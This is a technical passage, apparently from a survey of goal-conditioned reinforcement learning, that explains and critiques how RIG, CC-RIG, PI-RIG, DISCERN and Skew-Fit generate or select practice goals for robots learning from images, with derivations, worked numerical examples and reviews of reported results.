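One reviewer of Nair and colleagues' paper found the range of tasks too narrow and objected to the changes made to the baselines. Those changes were hard to avoid, because no earlier method learned to reach many different goal images without a reward based on true positions, but they affect what the comparison can show. The three image-based baselines didn't choose their own practice goals. They were given real images from the same distribution as the test goals, which should have helped them. RIG still outperformed them using goals it had generated itself, so those goals must have been good enough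 for practice. But its margin probably came more from the latent codes and the reward than from the goal sampler.

### Where the first images came from

RIG can set a goal with the puck in the far corner only if its autoencoder was trained on similar images. Another reviewer of Nair and colleagues' paper noted that the initial exploration must already cover the state space well, and asked whether the autoencoder and the policy could learn together. Oller, in an overview of RIG and its successors, likewise remarks that anyone who trains the autoencoder first has to hope the original data are broad enough.

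The RIG paper and its supplement say that a random policy produced the initial images. But in the appendix to the 2020 Skew-Fit paper, Pong and colleagues write that the original method trained its autoencoder in advance on images sampled uniformly from each environment's state space. In a simulator, this means placing the arm and the puck at random positions and taking a picture, so the robot doesn't have to move the puck there.

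The later account is probably correct for the simulated experiments. The same six people wrote both the RIG and Skew-Fit papers, so they were describing their own earlier work when they explained why they had dropped this step from their new comparison. The supplement to the RIG paper lists settings and describes the environments in detail, but it doesn't explain how the 100 or 10,000 images were produced. Most likely, the designers meant others to use the method with a random policy, but produced the simulated results with uniform images. A random policy is more plausible for the real robot, because a program cannot place a physical puck at uniformly random positions.

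The difference determines how closely RIG's goals were tied to the robot's own experience. A goal space learned from a random policy's images reflects what the robot happened to do. When Pong and colleagues ran a random policy in a simulated door-opening task, most of the images showed a closed door. If the images are uniform instead, the goal space covers pucks all over the table before the robot has touched one. The goals then depend on someone else supplying sufficiently varied images, as in the experiments of Péré and colleagues. If the simulated results did rest on uniform images, they show that a robot can learn to reach a broad range of imagined goals, but not whether it could have discovered that range itself.

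In one experiment in the supplement, the goal space does depend on the states the robot has visited. The autoencoder starts out untrained, and every 3,000 time steps RIG trains it on all the images the policy has encountered so far. This produced a good policy, much better than the one learned with an autoencoder that stayed untrained. Nair and colleagues conclude that RIG doesn't need a predefined set of images. However, they tested this on a slightly easier pushing task, with the range of goals cut to three quarters of its original width. When Pong and colleagues later used the same version of RIG on other tasks, its goals collapsed to states near the start.

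The main text of the RIG paper also cites this experiment as evidence that fine-tuning the autoencoder during practice improves performance. But the experiment compares an autoencoder trained from scratch during practice with one trained in advance and one never trained. To measure the effect of fine-tuning, one would have to train an autoencoder in advance and then compare RIG with and without further training. Fine-tuning may well help when the policy reaches unfamiliar states.

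### Goals that don't fit the present scene

Even a varied set of images can lead to impossible goals. If some images show a red puck and others a blue one, the fitted prior may produce a goal with a red puck in an episode where only the blue one is on the table. Nair, Pong and colleagues (2019), in *Contextual Imagined Goals for Self-Supervised Robotic Learning*, identify this as a key limitation of RIG. RIG assumes that the robot can reach every state in the dataset at any time, which is roughly true as long as every episode starts with the same objects.

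Their method, context-conditioned RIG (CC-RIG), separates what can change during an episode from what stays fixed. It encodes the first image of the episode, s₀, as a context code z_c, and uses a second code z_t for the later image s_t. Training maximizes

E[log p(s_t | z_t, z_c)] − β · D(q(z_t | s_t, z_c) ‖ p(z_t)) + log p(s₀ | z_c).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of the later image from both codes, and the last term rewards accurate reconstruction of the first image from z_c alone. Because the objective penalizes only z_t, training favors storing the puck's color, the background and the lighting in z_c and reserving z_t for what z_c cannot supply, such as the puck's new position. To set a goal, CC-RIG draws z_t from the prior and combines it with the z_c of the current episode. Relabeling also keeps z_c, so a substitute goal never changes the color of the puck.

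The researchers tested this on a simulated pushing task with a new random puck color in every episode. Standard RIG never improved on its initial random policy, while CC-RIG approached the performance of an oracle with access to true positions. In a second task, a colored point had to get around walls in one of 15 arrangements. CC-RIG again came close to the oracle but needed more samples, while RIG leveled off at a poor result.

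These goals can also describe scenes the robot has never seen. When the puck has a new color in each episode, the robot has often seen other pucks in the far corner but not the current one. A goal that puts the current puck there combines a familiar position with an unfamiliar object, much as IMAGINE combines familiar words into new goals.

Nair and colleagues had a real robot arm interact randomly with 20 objects for about three hours, collecting 50,000 samples. They trained both the autoencoder and the policy on these samples, then had the arm practice briefly. The table shows the object's final distance from its target.

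| Method and objects | Distance in the image (pixels) | Physical distance (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| RIG | 93.9 ± 41.7 | 17.1 ± 8.2 |
| CC-RIG | 56.8 ± 34.5 | 14.0 ± 6.9 |
| CC-RIG, objects not used in training | 53.1 ± 24.9 | 11.5 ± 2.9 |

The pixel distances are means over 40 runs per method, and the gap between RIG and CC-RIG is about four times its standard error. The physical distances are medians over only 10 runs, and the 3 cm difference is small compared with the variation between runs. The slightly better results on unfamiliar objects suggest that the policy generalizes, but they probably don't mean that new objects are easier to push.

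The contribution of self-set goals to exploration is less clear. In a simulated experiment, Nair and colleagues loaded 100,000 samples of random interaction into the replay buffer and trained the policy on them before it practiced any goals of its own. This initial training produced a reasonably good policy, and practice improved it only slightly. Random actions had apparently covered most of what the tests required. The researchers expect practice to matter more in environments where random actions rarely produce a meaningful interaction.

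Conditioning on the scene does not guarantee that a goal is reachable either. The autoencoder still pushes the possible outcomes for every scene towards the same Gaussian distribution, which Oller considers restrictive. Visuomotor affordance learning (VAL), a 2021 successor, therefore trains a separate, more flexible model to propose goals for a given starting image. A goal may also suit the scene but be too many steps away for the policy to reach directly. LEAP, a 2019 method, addresses this by using the value function to choose intermediate goals that the policy can reach one after another.

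### Screening goals with physics

A more recent proposal filters out goals that would break the laws of physics, such as a puck floating in the air or an object inside a wall. Nguyen, Ton and colleagues (2025), in *Physically-Grounded Goal Imagination*, published in November 2025, call their version physics-informed RIG (PI-RIG). It divides the latent space into variables for the state and motion of objects and variables for the appearance of the scene. The decoder includes a fixed layer that encodes known physical relationships, which training cannot change. To set a goal, PI-RIG draws several candidates from the prior and chooses among them with probability proportional to

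P(z_g) · R(z_g | s_t),

where P scores whether the candidate is physically plausible and R estimates whether the robot can reach it from its current state s_t.

Suppose there are three candidate goals. A floating puck scores 0.1 for plausibility and 0.5 for reachability, a puck in the far corner scores 0.9 and 0.2, and a puck near the hand scores 0.9 and 0.9. The products are 0.05, 0.18 and 0.81, so PI-RIG picks the floating puck about 5% of the time, the far corner 17% and the nearby position 78%. The filter rejects most impossible goals, but it also makes the agent practice difficult goals less often, and the agent must attempt these to expand the range of goals it can reach. The size of this effect depends on how well the reachability estimate tracks the agent's progress.

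PI-RIG also requires more manual work than RIG. Engineers have to write physical constraints for each task, such as friction and momentum for pushing or gravity and grasping for lifting, and part of the training objective uses labeled examples of the physical variables.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on simulated reaching, pushing and pick-and-place tasks. They report the following final distances to the target, where lower is better.

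| Method | Reaching | Pushing | Pick-and-place |
|---|---|---|---|
| PI-RIG | 0.120 | 0.129 | 0.163 |
| RIG | 0.218 | 0.144 | 0.188 |
| CC-RIG | 0.267 | 0.188 | 0.379 |
| Skew-Fit | 0.204 | 0.100 | 0.258 |
| Oracle | 0.008 | 0.021 | 0.160 |

These figures do not fully support the paper's conclusions. According to the text, PI-RIG has the best object distance on the pushing task among the methods that learn from images, but Skew-Fit's is lower. In the captions to the learning curves, PI-RIG's final distance on that task is about 0.04, less than a third of the value in the table. The text also says that PI-RIG has the lowest latent distance in all three environments, but RIG's is lower on pick-and-place, and latent distances from different encoders are hard to compare anyway. PI-RIG does beat standard RIG on every task, by 10% to 45% according to the table and 46% to 64% according to the captions,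 so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

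## Sampling goals from stored observations: DISCERN

An agent can also use images it has stored as practice goals, without learning to generate new ones. Unlike a vector drawn from RIG's fitted prior, a stored image always shows a scene that occurred. The hard part is then designing the reward, because the agent can seldom recreate a whole image. In the video game Seaquest, for example, the player can steer a submarine back to an earlier spot, but the fish around it will have moved.

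*Unsupervised Control through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards* (Warde-Farley, Van de Wiele et al., 2018), from DeepMind, introduced DISCERN (Discriminative Embedding Reward Networks). DISCERN stores a fixed number of past observations as goals and learns which features of a goal image the agent should match.

### A game of signaling and guessing

Warde-Farley and colleagues describe training as a cooperative game between an imitator and a teacher. The imitator is the goal-conditioned policy, which receives a goal image and acts for a fixed number of steps. The teacher is a second network, the discriminator, which receives the final state and estimates the probability that each of several candidate images was the goal. Both do well when the discriminator gives the true goal a high probability. For example, if the goal image shows a half-open door and the robot leaves the door half open,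 the discriminator can identify that image as the goal.

The policy receives a single reward, between 0 and 1, after the last action of each attempt. An attempt lasted 50 steps in the video games and 100 in the simulated control tasks. Each attempt started where the previous one had ended.

### Why the goal entropy drops out

The game follows from the mutual information between the goal G and the final state S, from which Skew-Fit also starts. Writing −H(G|S) as an average log probability gives

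I(S;G) = H(G) + E[log p(g | s)].

Here p(g | s) is the true probability that the agent was pursuing g, given that it ended in s. This probability depends on the policy and the environment and is hard to compute, so DISCERN replaces it with the discriminator's estimate, q(g | s). On average, log p exceeds log q by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which is never negative. It follows that

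I(S;G) ≥ H(G) + E[log q(g | s)].

Training the discriminator raises the right-hand side by bringing q closer to p. Training the policy raises it by making the final state more revealing. Neither network can change H(G), because the goal sampler has already drawn the goal before either of them acts. Warde-Farley and colleagues therefore discard that term and train both networks on

J = E[log q(g | s)].

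Dropping a constant does not affect which policy or discriminator is best for a given goal distribution, but it removes the only part of the formula that depends on how varied the goals are. If a robot practices all four door positions and its discriminator gives the right goal a probability of 0.9, its J is log₂ 0.9, or about −0.15 bits, and its mutual information is at least 1.85 bits. A robot whose only goal is a closed door has a higher J of 0, the maximum, because there is nothing to guess, but its mutual information is zero.

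The trained objective therefore doesn't reward broader goals, and it doesn't narrow them either, since neither network chooses the goals. The derivation follows variational intrinsic control, a 2016 method for learning abstract skills, but omits that method's aim of maximizing the entropy of its set of skills. Any broadening in DISCERN has to come from the rule for storing goals. Skew-Fit later made goal entropy an explicit aim again.

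### A buffer of 1,024 images

DISCERN samples its goals uniformly from a buffer of 1,024 past observations. The finite buffer also makes the discriminator practical, because choosing among stored images is an ordinary classification problem, while estimating a probability for every possible image would be very difficult.

At every step, the current observation has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being considered for the buffer. Warde-Farley and colleagues tried two rules for what happens next:

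- Under the uniform rule, the new image overwrites a randomly selected entry.
- Under the diverse rule, it overwrites the selected entry if that entry is closer to the rest of the buffer than the new image is. Otherwise it does so only 1 time in 1,000. Distance here means the straight-line distance between pixel values.

The uniform rule makes the buffer a rough sample of what the agent has seen recently. An entry lasts about a million steps on average. The learning curves for the control tasks in the review version of *Unsupervised Control through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards* run to about 200 million steps, long enough to replace each entry roughly 200 times.

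The table shows how much the rules can differ for the robot whose door is closed in 97% of its observations and in each of three other positions in 1%. The calculation assumes that these shares stay fixed and that images of different positions are all equally far apart. It measures closeness to the buffer by average distance from the buffer's images.

| | Uniform rule | Diverse rule |
|---|---|---|
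| While closed doors predominate, how often a rarer image overwrites a selected closed-door image | Always | Always |
| While closed doors predominate, how often a closed-door image overwrites a selected rarer image | Always | 1 time in 1,000 |
| Closed-door images in the long run | About 993 | About 256 |
| Images of each other position in the long run | About 10 | About 256 |
| Entropy of the goal distribution | About 0.24 bits | About 2 bits |

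Under the diverse rule, the robot would practice opening the door in three quarters of its attempts instead of 3%. The split stays even unless the three rarer positions together make up less than about 0.3% of observations, in which case the 1-in-1,000 exceptions let closed doors take up more than a quarter of the buffer.

*An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022), a survey, describes the diverse rule as gradually building a uniform distribution of states. Warde-Farley and colleagues claim only that the rule is an attempt to get closer to one, which seems the safer description. If closeness means average distance, the rule favors extremes, just as the points at the two ends of a line are farthest on average from the others. With real images, pixel distance also counts a new arrangement of fish as variety, so noise that the agent cannot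 control can fill the buffer.

The researchers found that the diverse rule greatly increased the coverage of states in the buffer, especially early in training, but do not say by how much. They plot success rates on the video games under both rules without stating the percentages, and they do not claim that the diverse rule helped the agent achieve more goals. It is therefore unclear how much the policy gains from the more varied goals.

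### How the goals drift as the policy improves

Neither rule takes the agent's skill into account, but the buffer still changes as the agent improves. An untrained policy in Seaquest may rarely take the submarine to the far corners, so few goals show it there. As the policy learns to reach more distant goals, it passes through new places, and some images of those places enter the buffer and become goals. Warde-Farley and colleagues call this a naturally induced curriculum.

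This also qualifies the claim that the policy cannot change H(G). The claim holds for the goal the policy is currently pursuing, but over millions of steps the policy's behavior determines which images can be stored. The policy is not rewarded for this effect, because its reward depends only on how well it matches the current goal.

The drift can be slow. An image that appears for a single step has a 0.1% chance of being considered, so most brief discoveries never become goals. Holding a new position for 100 steps raises the chance to about 10%. The uniform rule also does little to diversify the goals once the policy has mastered them. If the agent reaches every stored goal reliably, its final states have the same distribution as the goals, and storing them leaves the buffer's proportions unchanged on average. New variety then has to come from the states it passes on the way, from changes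 it did not cause, or from random actions. DISCERN runs many copies of the agent in parallel, each with a different probability of acting at random, which supplies some of this variety.

### Learning what counts as a match

The discriminator compares the final state with the true goal and four decoys, which DISCERN draws at random from the same buffer of 1,024 images. The policy's image-processing network turns each image into a list of features, and a small additional layer converts these into a vector of 32 numbers, scaled to length 1. Training the discriminator to identify the true goal updates only this last layer, which limits how much the discriminator can adapt.

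Let e(s) be the resulting vector for an image s. The similarity between the final state and the goal is

ℓ_g = e(s_T) · e(g),

the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The discriminator's probability for the true goal is

q = exp(5ℓ_g) / [exp(5ℓ_g) + Σ exp(5ℓ_d)],

where the sum runs over the four decoys d. Training raises q by moving the final state's vector closer to the goal's and farther from the decoys'.

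Suppose the final state has a similarity of 0.9 to the goal and similarities of 0.2, 0.1, 0 and −0.3 to the decoys. The discriminator gives the goal a probability of about 0.94. If the first decoy happens to have a similarity of 0.8 instead, the probability falls to about 0.61, although the agent has done nothing differently.

The policy's reward is therefore max(0, ℓ_g) rather than log q, which the derivation would suggest. In both cases above, this reward is 0.9. Warde-Farley and colleagues found that it behaved better because it stays between 0 and 1 and does not vary with the decoys. With this reward, however, the policy no longer directly maximizes the bound on mutual information.

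DISCERN also uses goal relabeling. In a quarter of cases, it replaces the goal with one of the last three frames of the attempt and sets the reward to 1. This relabeling also trains the discriminator to give similar vectors to images close together in time.

Two preliminary experiments on the games Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge suggest that the method needs both the learned reward and relabeling. With relabeled goals only, the agent achieved 12% of test goals on Seaquest and 11.4% on Montezuma's Revenge, about as many as a random policy. Every relabeled attempt ends in a reward of 1, so the policy probably had no failures to learn from. Without relabeling, the agent achieved 11.4% and 8%. Early in training, the final states contain little information about the goals, which may leave the discriminator with too little to learn from.

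### Why the reward ignores the fish

In Seaquest, training favors vectors that represent the submarine and leave out the fish. The agent cannot move the fish, so their positions at the end of an attempt are largely unrelated to their positions in the goal image. A vector that encoded them would sometimes match a decoy by chance, and the discriminator would misidentify the goal. The submarine's position helps the discriminator as soon as the policy has some control over it. The policy is then rewarded for placing the submarine correctly, which makes the submarine's position still more informative.

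RIG's reward has no such mechanism. Its autoencoder learns to reconstruct images, so anything that takes up enough of the picture can influence the distance between codes, whether or not the agent controls it. Relabeling probably weakens the effect in DISCERN somewhat, since the fish in a frame from the end of the attempt resemble those in the final state, but only a quarter of the training examples are relabeled.

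The guessing game can also fail to reward control of features that the agent could learn to control. In cartpole, a cart moves along a track with a pole hinged to it, and gravity makes the upright pole fall. If the cart had 20 distinguishable positions, all equally common in the buffer, there would be an 81% chance that none of the four decoys shared the goal's cart position. The discriminator could then usually identify the goal from the cart alone, so representing the pole would help less. The discriminator also can't distinguish a feature the agent cannot yet control from one it can never control, because in both cases the feature's final state carries no information about the goal. If the reward doesn't depend on such a feature, it gives the policy little training signal for controlling it, even when the goal images show the feature in many different states.

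### Video games, control tasks and a 3D maze

Warde-Farley and colleagues compared DISCERN with agents whose rewards came from pixel distance, an autoencoder, or an adversarial network trained to distinguish a pair of identical goal images from a pair containing the goal and the agent's final state. All the agents had the same policy architecture and relabeling, so the comparison tests the reward, not the choice of goals.

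From a standard set of 57 Atari games, the researchers chose Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge, where they could write a program to locate the player's submarine or character. They counted a goal as achieved if this avatar's final position was off by no more than 10% of the playable area's width and 10% of its height. For a goal away from the edges, about 4% of the playable area meets this criterion. DISCERN achieved a large fraction of a fixed set of goals in both games, while none of the alternatives did so reliably. In Seaquest, it matched the submarine's position and ignored the fish, as expected from the argument above.

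The second set of tests used the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated physical tasks, and the agents saw only images. The researchers tested 100 goals per task, with 20 trials per goal. In the main comparison, which used the uniform rule, they trained each method five times. They again allowed an error of 10% of the possible range in each controllable dimension. DISCERN did better than the alternatives on several tasks but not all.

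The failures were often partial:

| Task | What DISCERN matched | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | The cart's position | The pole's angle |
| Finger, which flicks a freely spinning object | The finger's pose | The spinning object |
| Manipulator, an arm that should bring a ball to a target | Several dimensions of the scene, more than any alternative | Almost every goal as a whole |

No alternative to DISCERN reliably matched any controllable dimension on cartpole or finger. The autoencoder agent matched both the cart and the pole when the pole hung down, where gravity holds it, but neither when the pole pointed up. DISCERN matched the cart in both cases, even for pole positions it had not seen in training. On manipulator, all the methods had negligible success at achieving complete goals.

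These tests provide little evidence of how much practice had expanded the range of goals the agent could reach. The researchers generated most of the test goals by acting at random for 25 steps from a starting state, so a random policy could easily reach those goals. For cartpole, they started with the pole upright to get more varied goals. They also limited each agent to 11 or fewer distinct actions and chose tasks for which this was practical.

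DISCERN was also trained on a water-maze level in DeepMind Lab, a first-person 3D environment. Averaged over 30 trials, the agent's final views had roughly the same wall and horizon positions as the goal images, but it did not learn to reach the place and viewpoint from which a goal image was taken. Broad features like these may have been enough to tell most goals apart.

### Choosing among the stored goals

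Because DISCERN samples uniformly from its buffer, a goal the agent has mastered is as likely to come up as one it has never achieved. The fixed time limit also relies on the agent being able to roughly achieve every sampled goal from wherever it is. Warde-Farley and colleagues acknowledge both points and find it encouraging that learning worked with such a naive sampler.

Later methods use the agent's progress to choose goals. *Diversity Progress for Goal Selection in Discriminability-Motivated RL* (Lintunen, Ady and Guckelsberger, 2024) replaces uniform selection with a learned rule for agents that, like DISCERN, earn rewards for making their goals identifiable. The rule builds a curriculum from observed improvements in how well the agent's behavior distinguishes its goals.

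*DISCOVER* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella et al., 2025) still chooses among goals the agent has already achieved, but aims at one difficult target task. It favors goals that the agent can probably reach but does not yet reach reliably, and that seem to lie toward the target. It adjusts the balance between these criteria during training, and worked best when the agent achieved about half its goals. After reaching a goal, the agent acts at random for the rest of the episode, so it may find states that are not among the stored goals.

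## State coverage as an objective: Skew-Fit

Skew-Fit makes the diversity of goals half of its training objective, whereas DISCERN's objective left it out. Pong and colleagues released the method in 2019 and published it in 2020. They wanted a goal distribution that gives every valid state the same probability, even though the agent starts without knowing which states are valid. Their method estimates how common each visited state is, over-represents the rare ones, and trains a generative model on the result, from which the agent draws its next practice goals.

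### From mutual information to a weight for each state

Skew-Fit relies on ordinary goal-conditioned training to reduce H(G|S) in the mutual information H(G) − H(G|S), and adds a way to raise H(G). In principle, it can be used with any goal-conditioned algorithm.

H(G) is highest when the goals are uniform over the state space. If the agent could draw states from the uniform distribution U, it could fit a generative model q to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the q that makes the average of log q(s) as high as possible. But it can only collect states from p(s), the distribution that its own policy produces. Importance sampling, a standard correction for data from the wrong distribution, turns the average over U into an average over p:

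E_U[log q(s)] = E_p[(U(s)/p(s)) · log q(s)] ∝ E_p[(1/p(s)) · log q(s)].

U(s) is the same for every state, so the weight of each visit is proportional to 1/p(s). If the agent visits one state a tenth as often as another, each visit to the rarer state counts ten times as much.

The agent can't compute p(s) either, since that would take an accurate model of both the environment and the policy. Pong and colleagues substitute q_t, the generative model from the previous round. The agent drew its goals from q_t, so if it reaches most of them, the states it visits should follow roughly the same distribution. The weight becomes

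w(s) = q_t(s)^α, with α < 0.

At α = 0, every visit would count the same. At α = −1, the weights make the full correction if q_t is accurate. Values in between correct more slowly but rely less on the estimate.

Each round then has four steps:

1. The agent draws goals from q_t, pursues them and collects the states it visits.
2. Skew-Fit computes w(s) for each collected state.
3. It resamples the collection, drawing each state with probability w(s) divided by the sum of all the weights.
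4. It fits the next model, q_{t+1}, to the resampled states by maximum likelihood.

### Five states over three rounds

Suppose an environment has five states, A to E, and the agent has visited them in the proportions in the first row below. The table uses α = −0.5 and assumes that the model is exact and the policy reaches every goal, so the goals sampled in one round are the states visited in the next. Entropy is in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

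| | A | B | C | D | E | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of visits | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 1.06 |
| Weight per visit | 1.29 | 2.00 | 3.16 | 5.00 | 10.00 | |
| Goals after round 1 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 1.41 |
| Goals after round 2 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 1.55 |
| Goals after round 3 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 1.59 |

The maximum entropy for five states is ln 5, or about 1.61. With α = −1, the agent would reach it in a single round. Values below −1 overshoot. At α = −2.5, state E would receive 86% of the goals and the entropy would fall to 0.52, half its value before any skewing.

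### Why Skew-Fit resamples

The derivation suggests importance weighting, which multiplies each state's contribution to the training update by its weight. Skew-Fit instead samples states in proportion to their weights and gives the sampled states equal weight in training. With enough data, both procedures target the same distribution, but individual updates vary much more under importance weighting.

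In the five-state example with α = −1, suppose each training batch has 64 states, the batch size Pong and colleagues used. Under importance weighting, about half the batches contain no example of E. Most of the others contain one, which counts as much as 60 examples of A, so the model shifts sharply towards E and back. Under resampling, a typical batch contains about 13 examples of E, each counted once.

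The problem is worse for images because their estimated densities vary widely. If the log densities of two images differ by 10 nats, their weights differ by a factor of about 22,000 at α = −1 and about 150 at α = −0.5.

Pong and colleagues compared importance weighting with resampling on images, mostly of a closed door, that a random policy had collected in simulation. Importance weighting made the variance of the training updates "catastrophically large" when the skewing was strong, and it became numerically unstable for α below −1. With resampling, the variance stayed close to that of unweighted training. They then trained three autoencoders and measured each one's negative log-likelihood on a uniform set of door images, where lower is better. The autoencoder trained on uniform images scored 20,175.4, the one trained on the unbalanced images with Skew-Fit scored 20,175.9, and the one trained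 on the unbalanced images without it scored 20,178.0. Skew-Fit closed about four fifths of the gap, but the gap was small and they trained only one network per condition.

Resampling makes the updates more stable, but it can't correct a wrong density estimate. If the model assigns a few images far too low a density, those images will fill the resampled batches. Pong and colleagues keep estimates from collapsing towards zero by fixing the variance of the encoder's output distributions and training only their means.

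### When skewing raises entropy

In practice, q_t only approximates p, the distribution of visited states, but Pong and colleagues prove that it doesn't have to be accurate. Suppose log p(s) and log q_t(s) have positive covariance over the visited states, so the model tends to assign higher density to states the agent visits more. Then there is some a < 0 such that skewing with any α in [a, 0) produces a distribution with higher entropy than p.

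The proof treats the entropy of the skewed distribution as a function of α. Write that distribution as

p_α(s) = p(s) · q(s)^α / Z_α,

where Z_α makes the probabilities sum to 1. The slope of its entropy H(α) is

dH/dα = −α · Var[log q(s)] − Cov[log p(s), log q(s)],

with the variance and covariance taken under p_α. At α = 0 the first term vanishes and the slope is −Cov[log p(s), log q(s)]. If the covariance is positive, the slope is negative, so moving α a little below zero raises the entropy. For the five states with an exact model, the covariance is about 0.67, and α = −0.1 adds about 0.07 nats.

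The same formula explains the overshoot. When the model is exact, q equals p and the slope simplifies to −(1 + α) · Var[log p(s)]. Entropy then rises as α falls from 0 to −1, and drops as α falls below −1.

A model that ranks the states' densities in the wrong order makes coverage worse. Suppose it assigns the five states densities of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20, so that A, the most visited state, looks like the rarest. The covariance is then negative, and skewing with α = −0.5 raises A's share from 60% to 69% and lowers the entropy from 1.06 to 0.91.

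The result guarantees that a safe range for α exists but does not give its width. The range may also change from round to round, so a fixed α that works early in training could be too strong later. Skewing can be stronger when the model q is flatter than p. If q is proportional to p^c with c between 0 and 1, q understates the differences between common and rare states, and the exponent that produces a uniform distribution is −1/c instead of −1.

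### What the convergence proof assumes

Even if entropy rises every round, the gains could shrink so that the distribution never approaches uniform. A second lemma is meant to rule this out. Let F be the map from one round's skewed distribution to the next. If the state space is compact, F is continuous, and F raises the entropy of every distribution except the uniform one, then repeating F drives the entropy to its maximum. The entropies rise and have an upper bound, so they converge. If their limit were below the maximum, F would still raise the entropy of a distribution at that limit, and by continuity it would also raise the sequence's entropy above the limit, contradicting convergence.

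Applying the lemma to Skew-Fit takes a longer list of assumptions:

| Assumption | Why the proof needs it |
|---|---|
| The state space is compact, or in the simplest case has finite volume | Otherwise no uniform distribution may exist |
| Goals are states | The agent can then turn visited states directly into goals |
| Visits have full support, so every state has some chance of occurring | Reweighting cannot add a state that never occurs |
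| The entropy of the visited states is at least that of the goals | More varied goals must lead to data that are at least as varied |
| The model gives non-zero density to every state the agent visits | Otherwise some weights are infinite |
| True and modeled log densities have positive covariance, and α is close enough to 0 | Skewing then raises entropy |
| The agent collects unlimited samples and the model fits the skewed distribution | The analysis ignores sampling and fitting errors |
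| The policy and the model-fitting procedure respond continuously to changes in their inputs | The gains cannot stall below the maximum |

A footnote in the paper reverses the condition on non-zero density, requiring the agent to visit every state to which the model assigns non-zero density. The proof requires the version in the table.

Pong and colleagues suggest getting full support from a policy that sometimes acts at random, in an environment where the agent can get from any state to any other. They add the entropy condition because a policy could otherwise ignore its goals and stay in one place. The five-state example shows what happens when the entropy condition fails. Suppose the policy ignores its goals and its visits stay at 0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01 in every round. With α = −1 and a model that initially matches the visits, the first round makes the goals uniform. In the second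 round the model assigns every state the same density, so all the weights are equal and the goals return to the original proportions. The goals then keep alternating between these two distributions. With α = −0.5 they settle at an entropy of about 1.29, well below the 1.61 of a uniform distribution. A replay buffer that mixes old and new data would reduce the swings, but the goals become uniform only if the agent can reach more varied states when it aims at them.

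The continuity assumption is stronger than it looks. The lemma measures the distance between two distributions by the difference in their entropies,

d(p, q) = |H(p) − H(q)|,

so two quite different distributions with equal entropy are at distance zero. A continuous map sends any two points at distance zero to points at distance zero. F must therefore map distributions of equal entropy to distributions of equal entropy, which means that the entropy of the next round can depend on nothing except the entropy of this one.

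Skew-Fit's reweighting doesn't have this property. The original five-state distribution has an entropy of 1.06, and so does one with probability 0.686 in the first state and 0.0785 in each of the others. With α = −0.5, an exact model and a perfect policy, reweighting raises the entropy of the original to 1.41 and that of the other to 1.48. The lemma as written therefore does not apply even to this idealized version of the algorithm.

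The conclusion still holds in some cases. With a finite number of states, the argument works under the ordinary meaning of continuity, in which two distributions are close if they give each state similar probabilities. Pong and colleagues also prove the idealized version separately, without the continuity assumption, for a state space of finite volume and an initial distribution with full support. A short calculation shows why that version converges. Each round raises the probabilities to the power 1 + α and rescales them, so after t rounds they are proportional to

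p₁(s)^((1+α)^t).

For α from −1 up to 0, the outer exponent shrinks to zero, so any positive number raised to it approaches 1. The proof in the paper's appendix uses α to mean 1 + α in the rest of the paper. Its range of 0 to 1 therefore matches the main text's −1 to 0, and α = 0 there means the strongest correction instead of none.

The published proof has a gap for continuous state spaces with an imperfect policy and an approximate model, which are the conditions for a robot with a camera. The proof still explains well why Skew-Fit should broaden the goals, but experiments are needed to show whether it does so in practice.

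### Skew-Fit inside RIG

For images, Pong and colleagues build Skew-Fit into RIG, whose β-VAE can also serve as the generative model q. To estimate the density of an image x, they draw ten codes z from the encoder's cloud and average

p(z) · p(x | z) / q(z | x),

the prior density of the code times the decoder's density for the image, divided by the encoder's density for the code. More than ten codes made little difference. The reward stays RIG's distance between codes.

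The combined method trains the autoencoder on skewed samples of everything the agent has seen, not just the final states used in the derivation. The skewed distribution also supplies new practice goals and half the substitute goals for relabeling. In most of the experiments, the practice goals were images drawn directly from the replay buffer; they came from the generative model only in the pushing task. The agent doesn't need a set of images in advance. In the image-based tasks, it trains the autoencoder without skewing for the first 5,000 steps because early density estimates are too inaccurate to be useful.

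### How RIG's goals collapse

Without skewing, RIG can get caught in a loop. If most early images show a closed door, the autoencoder learns mainly to reproduce closed doors, and codes drawn from its prior decode to closed doors. The robot then practices leaving the door closed, which adds more closed-door images to the buffer. At best, unweighted training preserves the proportions in the data, but in practice it probably loses some of the rarest images each time, because reproducing them well barely improves the average score.

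Pong and colleagues observed this collapse in all three of their simulated image tasks, where they trained RIG's autoencoder alongside the policy instead of beforehand. Besides the closed doors, RIG's goals often showed the puck at its starting position, and the object to be lifted stayed in the same place. As its goals would suggest, RIG's policy learned to reach only states near the start. With Skew-Fit, the puck positions also varied, and some goals showed the object in the air.

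Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier (2025), in *Imagine Beyond!*, found the same failure in mazes observed as overhead images. RIG eventually got stuck at the first U-turn, and its encoder almost stopped changing. They then tried to improve RIG by drawing 100 candidate goals from its prior and choosing among them by novelty or difficulty. The best rule, which favored candidates in sparsely visited parts of the latent space, still reached less than 60% of test goals on average. A goal sampler can only choose among the candidates it receives, and few or none of RIG's candidates decoded to images of the far side of the maze. This supports skewing the model's training data as well as the choice of goals.

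### The ant labyrinth

Pong and colleagues tested exploration without the complications of images by having a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", walk to target positions in a labyrinth. The robot controls eight joints and observes 29 numbers, and the reward is the negative distance to the target. Random joint movements don't take it far from its starting point. The walls make some positions invalid, and the robot isn't told which ones. The goals had spread to near-uniform coverage in an earlier test with four rooms and an almost perfect policy, but here the robot had to learn to walk at the same time.

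In six runs of each method, only Skew-Fit made significant progress. The alternatives included hindsight relabeling, DISCERN's rule for storing goals, a generative network that proposes goals of suitable difficulty, and an exploration bonus for new states. The three goal-sampling methods mostly set goals near where the robot started. The bonus outweighed the reward for reaching goals, so the robot had little incentive to reach them.

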